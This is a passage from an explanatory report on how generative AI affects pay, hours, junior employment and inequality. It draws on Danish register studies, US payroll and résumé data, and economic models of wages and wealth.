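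These figures cover only programmers. An office manager who builds a small program to match invoices doesn't publish a release, and Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies make for internal use, so their counts miss most of the programs that non-programmers make for themselves. Those programs may be the main gain in new tasks from natural-language interfaces. The bottleneck probably carries over to offices. If every salesperson can produce a customer list in a minute, whoever knows the accounts has more lists to check. But the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

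### Pay and hours in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 on how they used AI, and linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation to see how each group's earnings had changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

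Users earned 4% to 9% more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. A simple survey comparison would have made this gap look like an effect of AI. DiNardo and Pischke had warned of this kind of error when they found that workers who used pencils also earned more. After accounting for the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction.

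The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, those who said they saved more than an hour a day, and those who had taken on new tasks because of AI. This last group comes closest to the office manager, although many of their new tasks were things like reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

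About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. If the savings were real, employers got more work for the same pay. But people may overestimate how much time they save, and the researchers could not check whether profits rose because they had no data on firms' finances after 2022.

*Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) uses the programmer Steve Yegge's phrase "AI vampire" for the problem of who keeps the hours that AI saves. Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience, can run four agents at once but is worn out by about eleven in the morning. He can stop then because he chooses his own hours, but most employees can't. Srinivasa Desikan draws on forum posts, blogs and conversations with friends in the industry, which show what the problem feels like but not how common it is.

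The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were common, and two years may be too short for pay to adjust. But most of the workers negotiate their pay every year, so employers had at least one chance to raise it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence on employment looks more worrying, at least for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month, up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could affect, as rated mostly by GPT-4.

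Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. There is no such gap among experienced workers.

This 19% is a gap between two numbers, not the share of young people's jobs that were lost. A graduate who becomes a lab technician instead of a junior analyst lowers the first number and raises the second, so the gap counts that person twice. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, but employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

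Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Base pay barely moved. The fall was largest in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mostly hand over whole tasks, and there was no consistent fall where they mostly work through tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and makes knowledge that comes with practice more useful. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely on practice, regardless of the share of graduates. But the link between textbook knowledge and slow growth for beginners disappears once the researchers adjust for that share.

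Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare US firms that adopted generative AI with those that did not, using online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the firms had done so by March 2025, but these employed 16% of the workers. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023, and the relative decline reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing as before.

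| Study | Data | Who is compared | Result for young or junior workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | People aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% below where keeping pace would have put them |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US résumés to early 2025 | Firms that advertised for AI specialists and firms that did not | About 9% lower after six quarters |
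| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish registers to December 2024 | Workplaces that encourage chatbot use and others | No difference |

The Danish result conflicts with the American ones. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point on the share of early-career workers, which was about 8%, so the largest effect they could not rule out was about 4% of those jobs. A 9% fall like the one at American adopters would have lowered the share by about 0.7 points, which they would have detected.

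The two groups of researchers measured adoption differently, which could explain some of this. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs almost nothing, and 43% of the Danish workplaces did it, whereas a firm that recruits a specialist is probably changing how it works. Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before the tools could do much of a beginner's job. Firms that expected this but had not yet adopted AI would be in the Danish comparison group, which would hide the effect. If firms expected too much of AI, some of the jobs may come back.

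The pattern in Sweden resembles the American one. ProMarket, an online magazine at the University of Chicago, describes evidence that Swedish employers more exposed to AI hired far fewer people aged 22 to 25, while layoffs and resignations changed only about a quarter as much.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

All of this coincided with other shocks. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive credit makes firms postpone expansion and hire fewer beginners. Technology firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

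Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that interest rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain why beginners lost most. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 percentage points. The adjustment is imperfect, because it relies on how jobs responded to interest rates before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods. Timing is a better argument, because the gap kept widening as interest rates came down from their peak.

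Over-hiring explains part of the fall in employment in exposed occupations. Employment in these occupations grew about 13 points more than in others up to mid-2020, then fell back to its earlier relative position by November 2022. If firms were only correcting the excess, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations hardly changes the result. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms within the same industry. They also tested whether junior employment at adopters reacts more strongly to surprise central bank decisions, and found no sign that it does.

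Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for weak hiring of juniors, because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, and beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their payroll data and found that the link remained. They also found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home.

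The result weakens most after adjusting for the share of graduates, who hold most of the jobs in the most exposed occupations. The gap falls from 18 points to 9, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring. But it may also remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

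The size of the gap is also doubtful. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the difference comes mainly from education, health care and public administration. Part of it reflects a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Young people in exposed jobs have probably lost ground and AI is a plausible cause, but a figure as high as 19% for the whole country seems unlikely.

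### What the job figures mean for people who are bad with computers

Neither American study measures how skilled people are with computers. A 23-year-old programmer is a beginner at work but far better with software than most 50-year-old managers, so falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI doesn't show that AI harms less skilled computer users. It may even show that AI helps them, if firms no longer need a graduate to write formulas because the manager can ask AI for them.

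Clerical jobs are closer to the question, because many clerks use software all day without being expert in it. The number of bookkeepers, however, had been falling for decades before AI. Bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are among the exposed jobs that people can't do from home. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This gap appears among workers up to the age of 30, not only those under 26, so experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

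Employers expect more of this. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies were more inclined to add technical ones. These plans may change, but they point to a risk that experiments with AI assistants can't detect. A clerk may become much faster with an agent and then lose the job because the employer needs one clerk instead of three.

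There is more evidence on programmers, but much of it doesn't apply to other computer users. The bottleneck in code review, the exhaustion from running several agents and the growth of unused apps all concern people who make software for others. For a time after ChatGPT appeared, base pay rose somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. Firms may have stopped hiring the lower-paid developers in that age group, which would raise the average without anyone getting a raise.

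### Expert work without elite training

The economist David Autor, who developed the theory of expertise with Neil Thompson, argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that good guidance from AI could let more people with a moderate amount of training do work that requires expert judgment. When computers took over routine office work, the difficult decisions stayed with a small number of highly trained people, such as doctors and lawyers. AI could supply part of what those experts know. Autor's best-known example of such work is that of the nurse practitioner, who diagnoses and prescribes after a shorter training than a doctor's. He presents this wider access as a possibility, not a forecast, and does not extend it to people with no training, who could not judge the guidance.

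For example, a bookkeeper might do some of the analysis that employers now give to a qualified accountant. The bookkeeper knows enough about the accounts to notice a strange figure, and the AI supplies the formulas and some of the technical accounting.

The best support for Autor's argument comes from Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation since November 2022. By December 2024, users also worked more hours in their latest occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job on average. The earnings of users who had switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

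That figure overstates AI's effect. People usually change occupation because the new job pays more, so a fair comparison would be with people who switched without using a chatbot. Moving to better-paid occupations accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points. Some people may also have switched first and then found a chatbot useful in an unfamiliar job. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that users and non-users changed occupation at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users are simply more inclined to switch.

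The pattern was strongest for moves into IT support and also appeared to some extent for moves into office clerk jobs. Workers in these jobs can often choose their own tools and need no formal qualification. The researchers found no similar pattern for teaching and accounting, which require several years of study. AI may therefore help people into jobs that were already fairly open, while qualification rules, such as those on who may prescribe drugs, still keep people out of the professions Autor most wants to open.

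American job advertisements give Autor's argument less support. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched advertisements to standard lists of tasks. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after 2023. If AI were passing expert work down to less experienced people, tasks typical of senior jobs should have become more common in those advertisements, but there was no measurable increase.

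The employment figures don't fit Autor's argument well either. If AI widened access to expert occupations, more newcomers should enter them and pay should fall. In the payroll data, fewer beginners enter and base pay hardly changes. Autor might fairly reply that his argument is about workers with moderate training, not the young graduates in those data, and that firms have so far used AI mainly to save labour. Nobody has yet followed moderately trained workers, such as bookkeepers or medical assistants, to see whether AI lets them do harder work and get paid for it.

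### If more people can do it, will it still pay?

When AI tools let more people do a job, they can lower the pay that made it attractive. In a hypothetical example, 100 specialists earn $60 an hour producing financial reports, and an AI tool lets 100 people who earn $25 an hour elsewhere do the same work. With twice as many people offering reports, pay falls to $40. The newcomers gain $15 an hour, the specialists lose $20, and customers pay less.

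Autor's hope and this objection describe the same event, the first from the newcomers' side and the second from the specialists'. They differ on how far pay falls. If lower prices lead many more firms to order reports, pay might settle at $50. If firms want hardly any more reports, it might drop towards $25, which would leave the newcomers no better off. Something like the worse case happened to stock and inventory clerks, whose number grew after 1980 while their pay fell.

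Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe AI's effect on pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. AI makes workers in an occupation more productive, which tends to raise their pay, and less scarce, which tends to lower it. According to their essay *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, productivity gains are larger in occupations that already require much expertise, which widens pay gaps, while easier entry narrows them. The essay does not settle which effect is stronger.

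Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate how AI could affect wages and inequality. In their model, AI can make people faster at a task, take it over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. They estimate how workers choose jobs and build skills from a survey that has followed young Americans since 1979, and they use language models to rate what AI can do for each task. In the middle one of three scenarios for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%.

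Almost all of the narrowing comes from simplification. As in the invented example, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most. Administrative occupations such as financial clerks shrink a lot. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs.

The forecast depends on two generous assumptions. Althoff and Reichardt assume that competition makes employers pay workers what they produce, so pay rises by the full gain in productivity, valued at the going price. In Denmark, workers who reported large gains saw no measurable rise in pay. They also assume at first that everyone uses AI. When they add a cost of learning to use it, higher for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. This second version is the relevant one for people who struggle with computers,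 and its results depend heavily on how easy the interface is to use. It is still a forecast based on machine-made ratings, and no wage data confirm it yet.

### Gaps inside occupations

Most experiments with AI assistants found that output became more equal among workers in the same occupation. Pay does not appear to have become more equal. In the US payroll data, starting pay for young new hires shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. Among people of all ages who stayed in their jobs, base pay grew slightly more slowly where exposure was higher. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are large in many exposed jobs.

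Other US data look worse for beginners. IESE Business School (2025) summarises research by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, updated in October 2026. It finds that wages in the most exposed occupations have been declining, especially for junior employees, and that workers in these occupations change jobs less often. Fewer job changes matter because an offer from another employer is one of the best ways to get a raise. The wage figures come partly from official averages for each occupation, which also change when the mix of workers changes, so they measure pay less directly than payroll records do.

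Changes in hiring can make pay look more equal even when nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm employs four senior analysts on $100,000 and two juniors on $60,000. If it stops hiring juniors and the two junior jobs disappear, average pay among its analysts rises from about $87,000 to $100,000 and the pay gap between them vanishes. The pay figures leave out the two people who would have had those jobs, so pay gaps are best read alongside hiring data.

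Outside experiments, juniors and seniors do different work. In a law firm, a new associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. An AI assistant that makes everyone's memos equally good doesn't make the associate equal to the partner, and it may leave the associate with less to do.

### Gaps between occupations

Whether AI widens the gap between well-paid and badly paid occupations depends on how it affects the well-paid ones, and forecasts of that effect differ. Earlier computing is an ambiguous guide. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that computers increased inequality between people with more and less education but reduced it between people with higher and lower cognitive ability.

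Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show why inequality is unlikely to follow a single trend. In their model, workers do each task themselves or hand it to the machine. In many cases inequality first falls and then rises as the machine improves, as in the model by Agrawal and colleagues, but the result depends on how the machine compares with the workers and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

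The data so far show little change. In the payroll sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% overall. Those occupations pay more than average, so slower growth there would, if anything, slightly hold back well-paid work. The difference is far too small to establish whether skilled or less skilled computer users gain more.

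### Workers and owners

There is less direct evidence on the gap between income from work and income from owning businesses and other assets than on the other gaps. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper that combines household data with a model, argue that optimistic and pessimistic accounts of AI and inequality describe different ways AI affects incomes. AI can reduce wage inequality by taking over the tasks of highly paid people and still increase inequality in total income, because highly paid people tend to own more of the businesses that save on wages.

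Ownership is already very unequal. According to a central banker's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the poorer half of US households holds under 3% of household wealth and the richest tenth holds 59%. If AI added $100 billion to the value of American businesses, and households owned those businesses in proportion to their total wealth, the richest tenth would gain $59 billion and the poorer half less than $3 billion. The office manager's agent may well add to the wholesaler's profit, but she benefits only if she owns part of the firm or he shares that profit with her.

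It is not clear that owners have gained much from using the tools, as distinct from selling them. Chen and Stratton found little extra output at firms that adopted coding agents, and Baslandze and colleagues think higher revenue is still to come at most of the companies they surveyed. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which US share prices rise by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%. The chart is not proof that AI moved income from workers to shareholders, though people have read it that way. Job openings were unusually high in 2022, interest rates were rising, and share prices reflect the future profits that investors expect, which AI may or may not deliver.
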